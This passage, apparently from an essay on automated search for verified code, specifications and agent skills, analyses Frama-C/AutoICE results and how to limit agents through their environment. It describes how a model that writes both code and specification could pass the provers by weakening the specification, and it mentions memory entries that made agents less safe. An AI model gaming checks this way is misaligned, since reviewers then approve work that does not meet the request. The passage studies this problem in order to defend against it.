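Every line of the specification is necessary. Without the requirement that the result equal an element of the array, a function could satisfy the specification by always returning the largest possible integer. Without the ban on changing memory, it could do so by filling the array with zeros and returning 0. A reader checking a specification therefore has to notice missing requirements, which is usually harder than spotting a mistake in a written one.

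The original request doesn't mention empty arrays. The proof failed for a parent that allowed them, and the search then added the condition that the array must have an element. This is sensible because the code starts by reading the first element. But the proof doesn't cover callers who pass an empty array, so somebody has to check whether that can happen.

Because the model writes both the code and the specification, it could also pass Frama-C's checks by weakening the specification. For example, if no caller can meet a function's preconditions, the function satisfies any guarantee in its specification. AutoICE prompts the model to keep the code consistent with the request, but the score depends only on Frama-C's checks.

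The reported success rates have the same limitation. Luo and colleagues report that the provers accepted 90.36% of the code in the best case, and up to 88.33% when the requests described only what the function should do. They don't report how many of the accepted specifications matched the request. The 88.33% comes from five runs on just 12 problems, using DeepSeek-R1. With the same model, a simpler method that repeatedly repaired a single program reached 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two methods differed by only one successful run.

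Once the provers accept a candidate, a reviewer can focus on the specification and skip the code. This saves little work in the array example, because the specification is about as long as the function. It saves more on a task like sorting, where a long, intricate algorithm and a short, slow one can have the same specification.

A person could save more work by approving the specification before the search and making it read-only. One careful reading would then cover every candidate, as with an evaluator. But writing formal specifications takes expertise that most developers lack, which is why Luo and colleagues want to automate it. Some goals also have no obvious specification. An engineer can require a cache heuristic to return one of the stored objects, but which object programs are least likely to need depends on future requests, so a search still has to rely on measured scores.

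### Prompts and skills

These methods don't carry over well to prompts and skills, because the effect of the text depends on the model that reads it. A program could enforce a 30-line limit on every skill or make the search fill in a form with fixed fields, but neither rule would determine what the agent does. Some agents rarely follow the skills they load, and the memory entries that made agents less safe were ordinary advice that most content rules would allow.

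A more reliable approach is to limit what the agent can do after reading the text. Suppose a company worries that a customer-service agent will learn to give refunds too freely. Writing "never refund more than \$50" in a skill works only if the agent loads the skill and follows it. If the payment software rejects larger refunds, the limit holds regardless of what the skills and memories contain, as long as the search can't edit that software.

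The payment software can enforce only the limits somebody has put into it. An agent could still give the same customer ten refunds of \$50 unless the software also checks the total. A strict limit also blocks some legitimate refunds, so a person has to handle the exceptions.

A coding agent is harder to restrict this way, because a single tool for running shell commands lets it do almost anything on the machine. The limits have to come from the environment instead. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM's agents in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access, and gave them no way to modify the host machine.
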